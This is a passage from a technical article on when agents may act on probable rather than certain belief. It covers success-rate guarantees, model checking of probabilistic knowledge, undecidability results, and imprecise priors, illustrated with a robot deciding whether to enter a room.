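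The construction has two agents, i and j, and assumes ε < p. Agent j holds a bit, which is 1 with probability p. If the bit is 0, j sends i the message m. If the bit is 1, j sends a different message, m′, with probability ε/p, and otherwise sends m. Agent i performs α whichever message it receives, and the condition for α is that the bit is 1. With p = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the three possible runs are as follows.

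| Bit | Message | Probability | Belief of i that the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | m | 1 − p = 0.05 | 0.9495 |
| 1 | m | p − ε = 0.94 | 0.9495 |
| 1 | m′ | ε = 0.01 | 1 |

Agent i always acts, so its success rate is p, the probability that the bit is 1. After receiving m, its belief that the bit is 1 is (p − ε)/(1 − ε), which is less than p. Its belief reaches the threshold only when it receives m′, which happens with probability ε.

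The construction works because receiving m′ makes i certain that the condition holds, so receiving the other message slightly lowers i's belief. If i could not tell the two messages apart, it would act with a belief of exactly 0.95 every time and always meet the threshold θ = 0.95. Because it can tell them apart, its belief is below the threshold in 99 percent of its acts, even though its actions and their results are the same.

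This is less alarming than it sounds, because the agent misses the threshold by only 0.0005. Enforcing the rule here would do more harm than good on most ways of counting. The agent could act only after m′, which in 100 runs would on average prevent five failures but also 94 successes. Lowering θ to 0.949 would let the agent act every time.

### How far belief can fall short

An agent with a high success rate can fall slightly short of the threshold very often, or far short of it occasionally, but not far short very often. This is because its average belief equals its success rate, so its average doubt, 1 − β(φ), equals its failure rate.

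Suppose the success rate is at least 1 − δε, for some δ and ε between 0 and 1. Then the agent's average doubt when it acts is at most δε. If its doubt exceeded ε in more than a share δ of its acts, those acts alone would push the average above δε. So its belief must be at least 1 − ε in at least a share 1 − δ of its acts.

Setting δ = ε gives the corollary behind the title of *Probably Approximately Knowing*. If the success rate is at least 1 − ε², then when the agent acts, its belief that the condition holds is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − ε. In this sense the agent "probably" knows, "approximately", that the condition holds.

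For a success rate of 0.99, ε² is 0.01 and ε is 0.1. If a protocol achieves this rate, then in at least 90 percent of the runs in which Alice fires, she must believe to degree at least 0.9 that both agents are firing. Other choices of δ and ε give other guarantees from the same success rate.

| Belief of at least | Smallest share of acts, at a success rate of 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | No guarantee |
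| 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 |

Constructions like the one with the two messages rule out any guarantee in the top row. At the other extreme, a success rate of 0.99 allows at most 1 percent of acts to be ones that the agent is certain will fail. In the original firing squad protocol, 0.9 percent of Alice's shots are of this kind, which is close to the limit.

The square root makes the corollary rather weak at ordinary thresholds. The firing squad's requirement of 0.95 guarantees a belief of only about 0.78 in about 78 percent of acts. To ensure a belief of 0.95 in 95 percent of acts through the success rate alone, a designer would have to require a rate of 0.9975. For a belief of 0.99 in 99 percent of acts, the rate would have to be 0.9999. Zamir and Moses point out that many distributed problems set thresholds much higher than 0.99. If the permitted failure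 rate is exponentially small, the limit on doubt and the probability of exceeding that limit are exponentially small too.

### A rule for each act or a rule for the average

When independence holds, the belief threshold rule is stronger than the success-rate constraint with the same threshold, because the rule implies the constraint but the constraint does not imply the rule. Whether the stronger rule is worth requiring depends on what the success-rate constraint would allow.

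A constraint of 0.95 would allow the robot at the door to enter after about one in nine "occupied" readings, which few building owners would accept. The robot would still meet the constraint because its well-supported entries would offset the reckless ones.

Zamir and Moses draw the practical lesson that an agent lowers its success rate whenever it acts on a low belief, and can raise the rate by refraining. When Alice had received a "No", refraining lost no successes, since those shots were certain to fail. In the example with two messages, it lost 94 successes in a hundred runs. A belief threshold can prevent many successful actions when many of an agent's beliefs lie just below it.

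A specifier can also combine the two rules by requiring a success rate of at least 0.95 and a belief of at least 0.9 whenever the agent acts. This would stop Alice from firing after a "No" and the robot from entering after an "occupied" reading, but agent i could still act after every message. The minimum belief excludes only clearly bad decisions, and the success rate sets how often the action must succeed overall.

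An inspector also needs different evidence to check each rule. With enough runs, he can estimate a success rate by counting outcomes, without knowing anything about the agent's information. If the rate is 0.99 and independence holds, he can also use the corollary to infer something about the agent's beliefs. But he can't determine whether the one failure in a hundred was bad luck or a shot that Alice knew was useless without a model of what she could have heard.

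Engineers who plan robots' movements face the same choice. A planner typically searches a tree of possible actions and observations. A common kind of safety constraint averages over the states the robot considers possible, then over the observations it might receive, and compares only the final average with a limit. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, object that individual values can differ greatly from this average, so the constraint ensures safety only in limited cases. Their planner constrains the beliefs themselves and prunes dangerous actions during the search, so the tree contains only actions that pass, even if the search stops early. In simulations, it found much safer actions than the baseline after only a few search steps. It also performed the task better, which they attribute to the pruned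 actions no longer affecting the planner's estimates. A stricter rule therefore need not reduce performance, at least when the alternative is a planner whose estimates include actions it should never take.

*Simplified Continuous High Dimensional Belief Space Planning with Adaptive Probabilistic Belief-dependent Constraints* (2023) uses a rule between the two, in which a condition on the robot's belief must hold with probability at least 1 − ε over the observations it might receive. The corollary's conclusion has this form, but such a rule is not a substitute for the success rate that implies it. A success rate of 0.99 implies a belief of at least 0.9 in at least 90 percent of acts, but that condition on belief guarantees a success rate of only 0.81, because the remaining acts might all fail.

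### Assumptions and later work

The theorems apply to finite systems in which every possible step has positive probability. The designer must fix in advance any choice that has no probability, so if the probability that go is 1 were unknown, the theorems would apply separately to each value of go.

Agents must also know the time and share a prior. Their average belief is guaranteed to equal the success rate only when both are calculated from that prior. An agent that calculates its beliefs from a wrong prior can be confident on average and still fail often.

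Finally, the agent must perform the action at most once in a run, so repeated actions need labels, such as "the robot's third entry". A success rate of 0.95 for that action is measured over third entries in different runs, and does not by itself limit the number of accidents in a single run.

No one seems to have directly extended the theorem to systems without these restrictions, but there is later work on related problems. *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels* (Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum, 2025) studies another Alice and Bob, whose messages get lost with a known probability. Alice starts with the number 0 and Bob with 1. They send each other one message, then each chooses a number between 0 and 1, aiming to minimise the expected gap between their choices. If the channel loses a tenth of the messages, the smallest achievable expected gap is 0.1. They can achieve it by agreeing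 that whoever learns of the disagreement moves to 0, which leaves them 1 apart in 10 percent of runs. They can also achieve it by agreeing to move to 1/2 instead, which leaves them 1 apart in only 1 percent of runs and 1/2 apart in another 18 percent. Because both plans have the same expected gap, anyone who minds large gaps more than small ones has to specify something other than the average.

In *Probable Approximate Coordination*, Livshits and Moses (2023) drop the assumption of finitely many runs and seek a guarantee on the whole run. Their agents must act in a fixed order after an outside signal, and message delays are random with no upper limit. The safe method is for each agent to act and then notify the next. With 99 agents and an average delay of one second per message, this takes about 99 seconds. If a supervisor instead notifies all the agents at once and they act together after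 12 seconds (acting simultaneously counts as acting in order), the run is correct with probability above 0.999.

The saving depends on having no threshold for each act. An agent whose message arrives after the 12 seconds acts at once. Unless that agent is last in line, the order can be right only if the next agent's message arrives even later, which has a probability below one in 100,000. The late agent is therefore almost certain when it acts that the order has already failed. Waiting would not fix the order, and the specification requires every agent to act eventually, so a belief threshold on each act would make the task impossible in those runs.

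## Model checkers for probabilistic knowledge and what they cannot decide

Every belief calculated so far came from a model small enough to work through by hand. For larger designs, engineers use a model checker, a program that determines whether a formal model of a system satisfies a given formula. Researchers proposed model checking in the early 1980s for systems without probabilities, and the hardware industry now uses it widely to verify chip designs.

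Several model checkers accept formulas that mention both an agent's knowledge and a probability, but most of them calculate something other than β, so they can't check the belief threshold rule directly. For some systems, no program can determine whether the rule holds.

### From a Markov chain to an agent's beliefs

A system usually has infinitely many runs, so a program needs a finite description of it. Van der Meyden and Patra use a Markov chain with partial observations. The chain has a finite number of states, a probability of starting in each, and a probability for each one-step transition. It also specifies which basic facts hold in each state and what each agent observes there. The runs are the infinite paths through the chain. The probability of any finite beginning of a run is the probability of its starting state times the probabilities of its steps, and the probabilities of all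 finite beginnings determine the prior.

The chain doesn't determine how much the agents remember. An agent's local state is the list of all its observations so far under *perfect-recall semantics*, and only its current observation and the time under *clock semantics*. Either choice turns the chain into a probabilistic interpreted system, with beliefs defined as before.

The robot at the door needs a chain with seven states. In the two starting states the room is empty (0.8) or occupied (0.2), and the robot has observed nothing. Each leads to two states in which the sensor shows a reading. All four of these lead to a state called "finished", which repeats forever. The robot's program is to enter after an "empty" reading, so the fact "enters" holds in the two states with that reading. The formula to check is

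AG(enters → Pr(empty) ≥ 0.95)

where AG means "at every moment of every run" and Pr is the robot's belief. The check takes four steps.

1. Calculate the probability of each state at each moment. After the reading, the four states have probabilities 0.76, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.18.
2. Group the states by the robot's local state. The two in which it enters form one group, since it has read "empty" in both.
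3. Add up the probabilities in that group. The total is 0.78, of which 0.76 comes from the state with an empty room.
4. Compare 0.76 with 0.95 × 0.78, which is 0.741. The first number is larger, so the robot's belief meets the threshold.

The robot enters at no other moment, and nothing changes once it has finished, so the formula holds.

The last step multiplies instead of dividing to turn a condition on belief into a comparison of two ordinary probabilities. Van der Meyden and Patra use the same method to show that, under clock semantics, any threshold on an agent's belief has an equivalent formula that doesn't mention that belief.

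With a single reading, both kinds of memory give the same answer. Suppose instead that the robot takes two independent readings and enters whenever the second is "empty".

| What the robot remembers | Readings before it enters | Belief that the room is empty |
|---|---|---|
| The present reading and the time | "empty" (second reading) | 0.974 |
| Both readings | "empty", "empty" | 0.997 |
| Both readings | "occupied", "empty" | 0.679 |

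At θ = 0.95 the program complies under clock semantics and violates the rule under perfect recall, although the robot enters in the same runs under both. If the software overwrites the first reading, clock semantics describes the robot correctly. Whoever writes the specification may still prefer perfect recall, so that a designer can't make a robot comply by deleting unfavorable evidence.

Perfect recall also makes the check take more computation. After 30 readings the robot has over a billion possible local states, while under clock semantics it has only two at any given time.

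### What the probability operators measure

Van der Meyden and Patra define a logic for these systems, CTL\*KP, which adds knowledge and probability to a standard logic of time. Its operator Pr is belief β, as in the formula above, so the logic can express the belief threshold rule directly. A second operator, Prior, gives the probability the agent assigned to a fact at time 0.

Comparing an agent's belief with its prior is useful in computer security. An eavesdropper who listens to an exchange should learn nothing about a password, so a specification should require that his belief about each password stays equal to his prior. Requiring only that he doesn't know the password is too weak, because he may have become almost certain of it. A designer also can't require that all passwords seem equally likely to him, because some, such as "123456", are common to begin with. A safety specification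 could require the robot's belief that a room is empty to exceed its prior, as well as meet a threshold. If rooms are empty with probability 0.96, the robot meets a threshold of 0.95 without using its sensor, and the added requirement would prevent it from entering on the prior alone.

The other logics build on PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), the usual language for checking probabilistic systems. A typical PCTL formula is true in a given state if the system will reach a goal from there with probability at least 0.95. The calculation starts from a known state and covers only what happens next, so it doesn't include an agent's uncertainty about the present.

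Wei Wan, Jamal Bentahar and Abdessamad Ben Hamza extended PCTL to agents with a logic called PCTLK. According to *Logic and Model Checking by Imprecise Probabilistic Interpreted Systems*, by Termine, Antonucci and colleagues, PCTLK attaches probabilities to transitions between states but not to its knowledge operator K, which comes from ordinary interpreted systems. *Model Checking Probabilistic Epistemic Logic for Probabilistic Multiagent Systems*, by Fu, Turrini and colleagues (2018), uses a logic called PETL, which also combines transition probabilities with a non-probabilistic knowledge operator. In PETL, an agent knows a fact if it holds in every state with the same observation, so the agent's knowledge doesn't depend on past observations or on how much time has passed.

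A specifier can nest these operators in two ways, and neither gives β. Take the robot just after an "empty" reading.

| Statement | How to express it | True of the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Its belief that it will meet nobody is at least 0.95 | Pr in CTL\*KP | Yes (0.974) |
| It knows that the probability of meeting nobody is at least 0.95 | K outside the PCTL operator | No |
| With probability at least 0.95, it will know before entering that the room is empty | K inside the PCTL operator | No |

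The second statement fails because the robot can't rule out a state in which somebody is in the room, and from that state the probability of meeting nobody is 0. The third fails because this robot never knows that the room is empty.

The second statement is still useful as a cautious substitute. An agent's belief in a future event is the event's probability averaged over the states the agent considers possible. If the probability is at least θ from each of those states, the average is at least θ too. A design that passes this check therefore satisfies the belief threshold rule, but so do many designs that fail the check. The two agree when the agent's only uncertainty is about the future. In a standard example, an online shop delivers an order successfully with probability 0.95. A customer who has just placed an order knows that the probability of success is at least 0.9, and her belief in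 success is 0.95.

PCTLK also has an operator for probabilistic knowledge, which attaches a numerical bound to K itself. Before using it for the threshold rule, a specifier should check how the tool weights the states that the agent can't tell apart. The result is β only if each weight is the state's prior probability at that moment, conditioned on the agent's local state. An operator called "belief" may not express β either. The one that Termine and colleagues define, for systems described by sets of probabilities, bounds the chance that a fact will *eventually* become true.

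### Policies that use only what the agent can see

In the robot's chain, the program was already fixed. Designers often want to check a system before choosing its program, or to find out how well the best possible program would do. The model then contains choices as well as probabilities, and the checker has to consider different policies, which are rules for making those choices.

An ordinary PCTL checker allows policies to depend on the complete state. For the robot, such a policy could be "enter if the room is empty". This policy never causes a collision, but a robot with an imperfect sensor cannot carry it out. Fu and colleagues therefore allow only *uniform* policies, in which each agent's choice depends only on what that agent has observed.

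Fu and colleagues prove that this realistic restriction makes checking undecidable, even with one agent, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. The problem becomes decidable if policies must also be memoryless, so that an agent always does the same thing when it sees the same observation, because there are then only finitely many policies. It is still NP-hard, and every known method for NP-hard problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

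Their algorithm represents all the policies with one set of constraints instead of trying them one by one. For each observation and action, a variable is 1 if the agent takes that action on that observation and 0 otherwise. For each state, another variable is the probability of reaching the goal from there, and equations relate it to the variables of the states that can come next. An SMT solver, a general program for finding values that satisfy a set of constraints, then searches for the policy with the highest or lowest probability of reaching the goal.

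Loops can make the solver overestimate the probability of reaching the goal. Suppose a policy sends a robot back and forth between two states forever. The equations then require only that the two states have equal probabilities, so a solver looking for the maximum would set both to 1, although the robot never reaches the goal. Fu and colleagues fix this by giving each state a step counter. The counter is 1 at the goal. In any other state from which the policy can reach the goal, it must be one more than the counter of some next state. The two states in the loop cannot meet this requirement, because each counter would have to be one more than the other. The solver must therefore set both counters to 0, and a further constraint then sets both probabilities to 0.

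Fu and colleagues tested the method on two problems from planning competitions, using a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory. In the first, two robots cross a grid in which every cell may make them disappear. In the second, two robots explore a grid, one taking pictures and the other testing for water.

| Quantity calculated | Grid | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability that a robot reaches its goal | 2 × 3 | 52 | 9 seconds |
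| Highest probability that a robot reaches its goal | 3 × 4 | 196 | 90 minutes |
| Lowest probability that a robot reaches its goal | 6 × 5 | 2,080 | 9 minutes |
| Lowest probability of a good picture and a successful water test | 5 × 5 | 22,500 | 4.4 hours |

The solver takes almost all of the time. The 196-state model took far longer than the 2,080-state one because only computing a maximum requires the step counters. Both minimums in the table are 0 because, in the exploration problem for example, a policy can leave the sensors unused.

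They also calculated the highest probability that both robots survive while the first always knows that they are in different cells. On a 2 × 5 grid, this was 0 if neither robot could sense the other and 0.338 if each could tell whether they shared a cell. The 0.338 is the chance of keeping this knowledge throughout the run, not the first robot's degree of belief at any moment.

*EPMC Gets Knowledge in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) presents a successor tool, EPMC-PETL, which accepts models in an extended version of the language of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker. The tool offers the exact method and an approximate one called UCT, which searches a tree of possible choices by simulation, concentrating on those that have done well so far. An approximate search can find a bad policy much sooner than an exact method, but if it finds none, one may still exist.

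Checking is easier if the model contains no choices. For PCTLK, researchers translate the model into an ordinary Markov chain and the formula into PCTL, then run PRISM. This takes time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the formula. But the number of states can be enormous, since ten components with ten states each have ten billion combined states. For concurrent programs, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of the description of the separate components, which is much shorter than a list of the combined states. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

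The relevant tool for β itself is MCK, a model checker from UNSW in Sydney that supports subjective probability as well as clock and perfect-recall semantics. Xiaowei Huang, Cheng Luo and Ron van der Meyden published its method for probabilities in 2011. The method handles formulas about what holds a fixed number of steps ahead, but not formulas about what holds at all future times.

### Checking by simulation

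Simulation can handle models too large for any of these methods. A statistical model checker generates many random runs and counts how often a formula holds. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the model. Ramesh and Rao, in *Statistical Model Checking for Probabilistic Temporal Epistemic Logics* (2022), used 2,335 runs, enough to estimate a probability to within 0.03 with 97 percent confidence.

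This advantage is lost when checking knowledge, because deciding whether an agent knows a fact at one moment of one run can require checking every combined state the agent considers possible. Ramesh and Rao sample these states too. If the fact is true in every sampled state, their algorithm counts the agent as knowing it. The algorithm never misses real knowledge, but it can report knowledge the agent doesn't have. If the fact is false in a fraction f of the possible states, this error occurs with probability (1 − f)^M, where M is the number of states sampled.

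In their main example, an epidemic, Ramesh and Rao calculated how likely a given person is to know, within ten steps, that at least 60 percent of the population is infected. With 30 people, the exhaustive method gave 0.778 after almost 16 hours, while sampling 102 states each time gave 0.792 in a fifth of a second. They report that sampling typically loses 1 to 2 percent in accuracy, but on a more complicated question about two people's knowledge, sampling gave 0.50 and the exhaustive method gave 0.40 after more than 500 hours.

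For a safety rule, the dangerous error is wrongly reporting knowledge of safety. With 102 samples, the algorithm will do this about 36 percent of the time if one possible state in a hundred is unsafe, and about 0.5 percent of the time if one in twenty is. A positive result is therefore evidence that unsafe states make up only a small share of the possible ones. This resembles a belief threshold, but the algorithm draws states uniformly, so a state that hardly ever occurs counts as much as a common one. The robot's chain has two states with an "empty" reading, one where the room is empty and one where it is occupied. Uniform sampling would make them equally likely to be drawn, although the first is 38 times as probable.

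One can estimate β by simulating complete runs and keeping only those in which the agent reaches the given local state. This works well for common local states. But the robot with two readings sees "occupied" and then "empty" in only 5.6 percent of runs, so 2,335 runs would leave about 131 to keep, enough to estimate its belief to within about 0.13. With perfect recall, most histories become rarer with every observation, so simulation soon produces hardly any runs that match a given history.

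### Why perfect recall makes the rule undecidable

More computing power would help with all of these difficulties, but it would not change van der Meyden and Patra's main result, that no algorithm can determine, for every Markov chain, whether an agent with perfect recall will ever believe a given fact to a degree above c.

Their proof uses an older result about probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton has finitely many internal states and reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter has its own table of transition probabilities. Some states are marked as final, and each word leaves the automaton in a final state with some probability. In a simple example, a machine starts in working order. The letter *a* breaks a working machine with probability 1/2 and leaves a broken one broken, while *b* always leaves the machine working. If "broken" is the final state, the word *aaaa* leaves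 the machine in it with probability 15/16, and *aaab* does so with probability 0.

The emptiness problem is to decide whether an automaton has any word whose probability exceeds a given number λ. In the example with λ = 0.9, *aaaa* is such a word. But mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide this for all automata. According to van der Meyden and Patra, 25 is the smallest number of internal states for which the literature explicitly states this result.

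They turn any such automaton into a Markov chain with an agent as follows.

1. Each state of the chain consists of an internal state of the automaton and the latest letter.
2. At every step, chance picks the next letter, with all letters equally likely, and the internal state changes according to that letter's table.
3. The agent sees the letters but not the internal state, and remembers every letter.

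Since every letter is equally likely whatever the internal state, seeing a letter gives the agent no direct evidence about that state. It tells the agent only which table applied. After watching a series of letters, the agent can therefore calculate its belief just as one would calculate the probability of a word, by starting from the initial distribution and applying the tables in order. Its belief that the automaton is in a final state equals the probability of the word it has seen. (The first letter doesn't count, because no transition has happened yet.)

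Every finite word has a positive probability of appearing, so the agent's belief can exceed λ at some point exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above λ. No algorithm can decide whether the belief can exceed λ, because such an algorithm would also decide the emptiness problem, which is undecidable.

This applies to the threshold rule. If "final" means "unsafe" and the agent acts at every step, the rule with θ = 1 − λ is violated exactly when some word has probability above λ. In *Model Checking Probabilistic Knowledge*, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2016) state the undecidable problem in this form, asking whether an agent *always* believes a fact to a degree of at least 1 − λ.

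Fu and colleagues also prove an undecidability result from the same problem about automata. In their proof, the agent chooses the letters by acting, and the question is whether some series of choices makes success likely enough. The agent in van der Meyden and Patra's proof makes no choices and only needs to remember what it has seen for the result to hold.

An algorithm can still find any violation that exists by going through all histories of length one, then length two, and so on, calculating the belief after each. But if the system complies, the search never ends, and there is no general method for deciding when it is safe to stop, so the search cannot confirm compliance.

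The stricter knowledge rule doesn't have this problem, because model checking with perfect recall and no probabilities is decidable. For a single agent, all that matters about its history is the set of states it considers possible, and a finite chain has only finitely many such sets. The checker can follow how one set leads to another until no new ones appear. With probabilities, the agent's history determines a distribution over states, and there can be infinitely many distributions, even over the same set of possible states. Moving from knowledge to probable belief therefore allows an agent to act more often but removes the guarantee that a computer can check the rule.

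### Clock semantics and the Skolem problem

An agent that sees only the present observation and the clock has finitely many possible local states at each moment. The proof above therefore doesn't apply to it, but a model checker would still have infinitely many moments to check.

A simple case is a robot with no sensor, deciding when to enter a room that people use. If the room is occupied, it becomes empty within the next minute with probability 0.57. If it is empty, somebody arrives with probability 0.03. If the robot believes with probability p that the room is empty, its belief a minute later is 0.57 + 0.4p. Over repeated updates, the belief approaches 0.95 from any starting value. Starting from 0.9, it rises to 0.93, 0.942, 0.947 and so on.

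With a threshold of 0.94, the check is easy. The robot is not allowed to enter during the first two minutes, and after that its belief stays above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.96, it is never allowed to enter. A threshold of 0.95 is difficult because the beliefs converge to it. In this example they stay just below 0.95, so the robot is never allowed to enter. If it had started from a belief of 1, they would have stayed above 0.95, and it would always be allowed to enter. In a chain with many states, the beliefs can move back and forth across the limit in a complicated pattern as they approach it, and calculating any finite number of them may not show what happens later.

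This leads to the Skolem problem, which dates from the 1930s. In a linear recurrence sequence, each term is a fixed combination of the preceding ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence, where each term is the sum of the two before it. The problem is to find an algorithm that determines whether a given sequence of this kind contains a zero. The related *positivity problem* is to determine whether every term is at least zero.

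S. Akshay, Timos Antonopoulos, Joël Ouaknine and James Worrell showed in 2015 that one can turn any such sequence of integers into a Markov chain and a number c such that the probability of a certain state at time n equals c exactly when the nth term is zero, and exceeds c exactly when the nth term is positive. This probability is the belief of an agent without a sensor. An algorithm that could always tell whether an agent's belief ever equals c would therefore solve the Skolem problem.

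The threshold rule uses "at least" instead of "equals", so it corresponds to the positivity problem. If the agent acts at every step and the state in question is unsafe, the rule with θ = 1 − c holds exactly when no term of the sequence is positive. Negating every term turns this into the question of whether all terms are at least zero.

When van der Meyden and Patra wrote in 2015, mathematicians had solved both problems only for sequences in which each term depends on a small number of earlier ones. A general solution would remove this obstacle under clock semantics, but it would not help with agents that have perfect recall, for whom the question is provably undecidable.

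The obstacle affects few thresholds in practice. Danièle Beauquier, Alexander Rabinovich and Anatol Slissenko showed in 2006 that an algorithm can decide a large class of formulas about probability and time for all thresholds outside a certain set, which can be made as small as one likes but not empty. The excluded thresholds lie close to the limits that the chain's probabilities approach. If θ falls there, the specifier can usually move it slightly, for example from 0.95 to 0.949, and no sensible safety case should depend on the difference. A threshold of exactly zero on the probability of harm also causes no difficulty, because the checker only has to find out which states the system can reach.

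Model checking under clock semantics becomes undecidable again if the formulas are too expressive. Van der Meyden and Patra describe a single chain with four states for which no algorithm can decide all formulas that multiply and add probabilities from different, freely chosen times. In this chain, combinations of the state probabilities at time n can produce the values (1/2)ⁿ and n(1/2)ⁿ. By multiplying such terms, a formula can express that any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in the natural numbers. Deciding whether such a solution exists is Hilbert's tenth problem, which Yuri Matiyasevich proved undecidable. The threshold rule doesn't need such formulas, because it compares one belief with one number at one time.

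### Specifications that a checker can settle

The simplest way to get a definite answer is to limit the number of steps. If the rule applies only to the first T steps, there are finitely many histories, and a checker can calculate the belief after each one exactly. This limit doesn't weaken the check for the robot at the door, because its task ends after one reading. For a machine that runs for years, a specifier can often divide the work into tasks of limited length and check one of them. The result applies to the other tasks only if each starts with the prior in the model, or if the check covers all the priors that could arise. A checker can also run alongside the machine and check only the next few steps from its present state.

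Another possibility is to restrict the facts to those that have the same value at the start of every run and can change at most once, such as "a component has failed". Huang and Kwiatkowska show that one can check whether an observer's belief in such a fact gets arbitrarily close to 1, even over an unlimited future and with perfect recall. This problem is PSPACE-complete. For example, one can check whether, after every failure, a monitoring program eventually becomes virtually certain that it has happened. The method does not cover fixed thresholds such as 0.95.

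Undecidability also doesn't rule out proofs about particular systems. Suppose the robot watches the room that people use, takes a reading every minute with its usual sensor, and remembers every reading. It may run forever, so a checker can't go through all its histories. But just before any reading, its belief that the room is empty is at least 0.57, even if it was sure a minute earlier that somebody was inside. An "empty" reading raises this belief to at least 0.926. Just before the next reading, a minute later, the belief is at least 0.940, and a second "empty" reading raises it to at least 0.993.

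A robot that enters only after two consecutive "empty" readings therefore satisfies the rule at θ = 0.95 for as long as it runs. One that enters after a single "empty" reading does not, because after a series of "occupied" readings, one "empty" reading would raise its belief to only about 0.93. Designers can make such proofs possible by choosing a simple condition for acting that guarantees a high enough belief whatever happened before. The robot will then sometimes stay outside even when its belief meets the threshold, as it might after one "empty" reading in a room that has long seemed empty.

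A machine-checkable specification should therefore state, in addition to θ, that the probability is the agent's belief given its own information, how much the agent remembers, and for how many steps the rule must hold. If the rule has no time limit, the designer should have to supply an argument like the one about two consecutive readings, because a checker can verify such an argument even when it could not have found it.

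## A robot at a door: how the prior changes the verdict

A model checker takes the prior as an input that somebody has to supply, and its verdict holds only for that prior. The robot at the door had a prior of 0.8, and one "empty" reading raised its belief to 0.974, enough to enter at θ = 0.95. With a prior of 0.5 and the same sensor and threshold, the same reading gives a belief of 0.475/0.525, or about 0.905, so the robot must stay outside.

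The prior at which the verdict flips is easiest to find with odds, meaning the probability that the room is empty divided by the probability that it is occupied. In this form, Bayes' rule is

odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the reading in an empty room divided by its probability in an occupied one. For an "empty" reading, it is 0.95/0.1 = 9.5. A belief of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 0.95/0.05 = 19. The robot may enter if the odds before the reading are at least 19/9.5 = 2, which is a prior probability of at least 2/3 that the room is empty.

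The same calculation gives the lowest sufficient prior for other evidence, if repeated readings are independent and the room doesn't change between them.

| What the robot has read | Lowest prior at which it may enter |
|---|---|
| "occupied" | 0.997 |
| Nothing | 0.95 |
| "empty" | 0.667 |
| "empty" twice | 0.174 |
| "empty" three times | 0.022 |

The top row is correct if the prior is, even though it looks alarming. When almost every room is empty, most "occupied" readings are false alarms. A designer who doubts the prior can make it matter much less by having the robot take a second reading.

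### When the prior is only a range

Suppose the designer got the figure of 0.8 by checking 30 randomly chosen rooms and finding 24 empty. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true proportion runs from roughly 0.6 to 0.9. Priors in that range give a belief between 0.934 and 0.988 after one "empty" reading. The threshold lies between those two values, so the sample doesn't settle the verdict.

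The specification could require a belief of at least θ under every prior in the range. The robot's belief rises with the prior, so only the lowest prior matters, and with a prior of 0.6 the robot must stay outside. A second "empty" reading would raise its belief under that prior to 0.993, and the robot could then enter. Alternatively, the specification could require a belief of at least θ under at least one prior. A prior of 0.9 meets that requirement, so the robot may enter at once.

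The second option is a poor safety rule because it can permit more when the designer knows less. If the designer could only say that the prior was between 0.5 and 0.96, the robot could enter without using its sensor. Under the first option, a wider range can only remove permission. But the second option can help an inspector prove a violation. If the robot enters after an "occupied" reading, its belief is at most 1/3 under any prior from 0.6 to 0.9, so the inspector can prove the violation without knowing which prior is right.

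A designer could also average the priors. Equal weights give a prior of 0.75 and a belief of 0.966, which permits entry, but someone then has to justify the weights too.

Philosophers have studied sets of priors as a model of rational belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold one prior and update it by Bayes' rule. Two of the model's known difficulties affect the every-prior requirement.

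One problem is belief inertia. If the committee includes every prior from 0 to 1, its beliefs still run from 0 to 1 after any number of "empty" readings, so the robot never enters. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance, but pointed out that nearly complete ignorance can still lead to useful conclusions. For example, if the lowest prior is 0.01, four "empty" readings in a row are enough for the robot to enter. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, likewise argues that inertia is no problem for a large class of imprecise beliefs.

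The other difficulty is dilation, in which evidence makes the range wider. Suppose everyone agrees that a room is empty with probability 0.96, so the robot may enter without a reading. A lamp above the door reliably indicates whether the room is occupied, but nobody knows whether "on" means occupied or empty, and the committee's probabilities that it means occupied range from 0 to 1. Whether the robot sees the lamp on or off, the committee's probabilities that the room is empty then also range from 0 to 1, and the robot loses its permission. It could have kept that permission by not looking. In coordinated attack, General A could similarly comply by not receiving B's report. Here, though, the better remedy is to find out how the lamp works.

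### Checking systems with imprecise probabilities

Termine and colleagues put ranges of probabilities into the model itself. Their *imprecise probabilistic interpreted system* resembles a Markov chain with partial observations, except that each agent has its own transition probabilities, and the model gives a set of candidates for them instead of exact numbers. In their example these sets are intervals, such as "from state 1, the system moves to state 3 with probability 0.1 to 0.6". They then combine the agents' intervals into one set for the whole system by multiplying the agents' probabilities for each transition and rescaling.

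Their language, EIPCTL, adds three kinds of statement to PCTL. The first limits the lowest or highest probability of an event, such as the system reaching a goal within a given number of steps. The second describes what an agent knows, or what a group of agents knows in various senses. The third is the belief operator mentioned earlier, which uses the agent's own intervals instead of the pooled ones. To find out whether an agent knows that the lowest probability of reaching a goal within t steps is at least 0.99, a checker proceeds as follows.

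1. Give each goal state the value 1 and every other state the value 0.
2. For each state that is not a goal, pick the allowed transition probabilities that make the average value of the next state as low as possible. That average is the state's new value.
3. Repeat the second step until it has been done t times.
4. Check that the value is at least 0.99 in every state that the agent can't tell apart from the actual one.

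Choosing the highest average instead gives the upper bound. Each choice is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently, so the whole check takes time polynomial in the number of states, as it does with exact probabilities.

In an example from Termine and colleagues, three agents share a system with three states, and agent i can't tell state 1 from state 2. The formula to check is that, in state 1, i knows that the system will reach state 3 within 150 steps with probability at least 0.99. They report that the lower bound on this probability reaches 0.99 from both states 1 and 2, so the formula holds.

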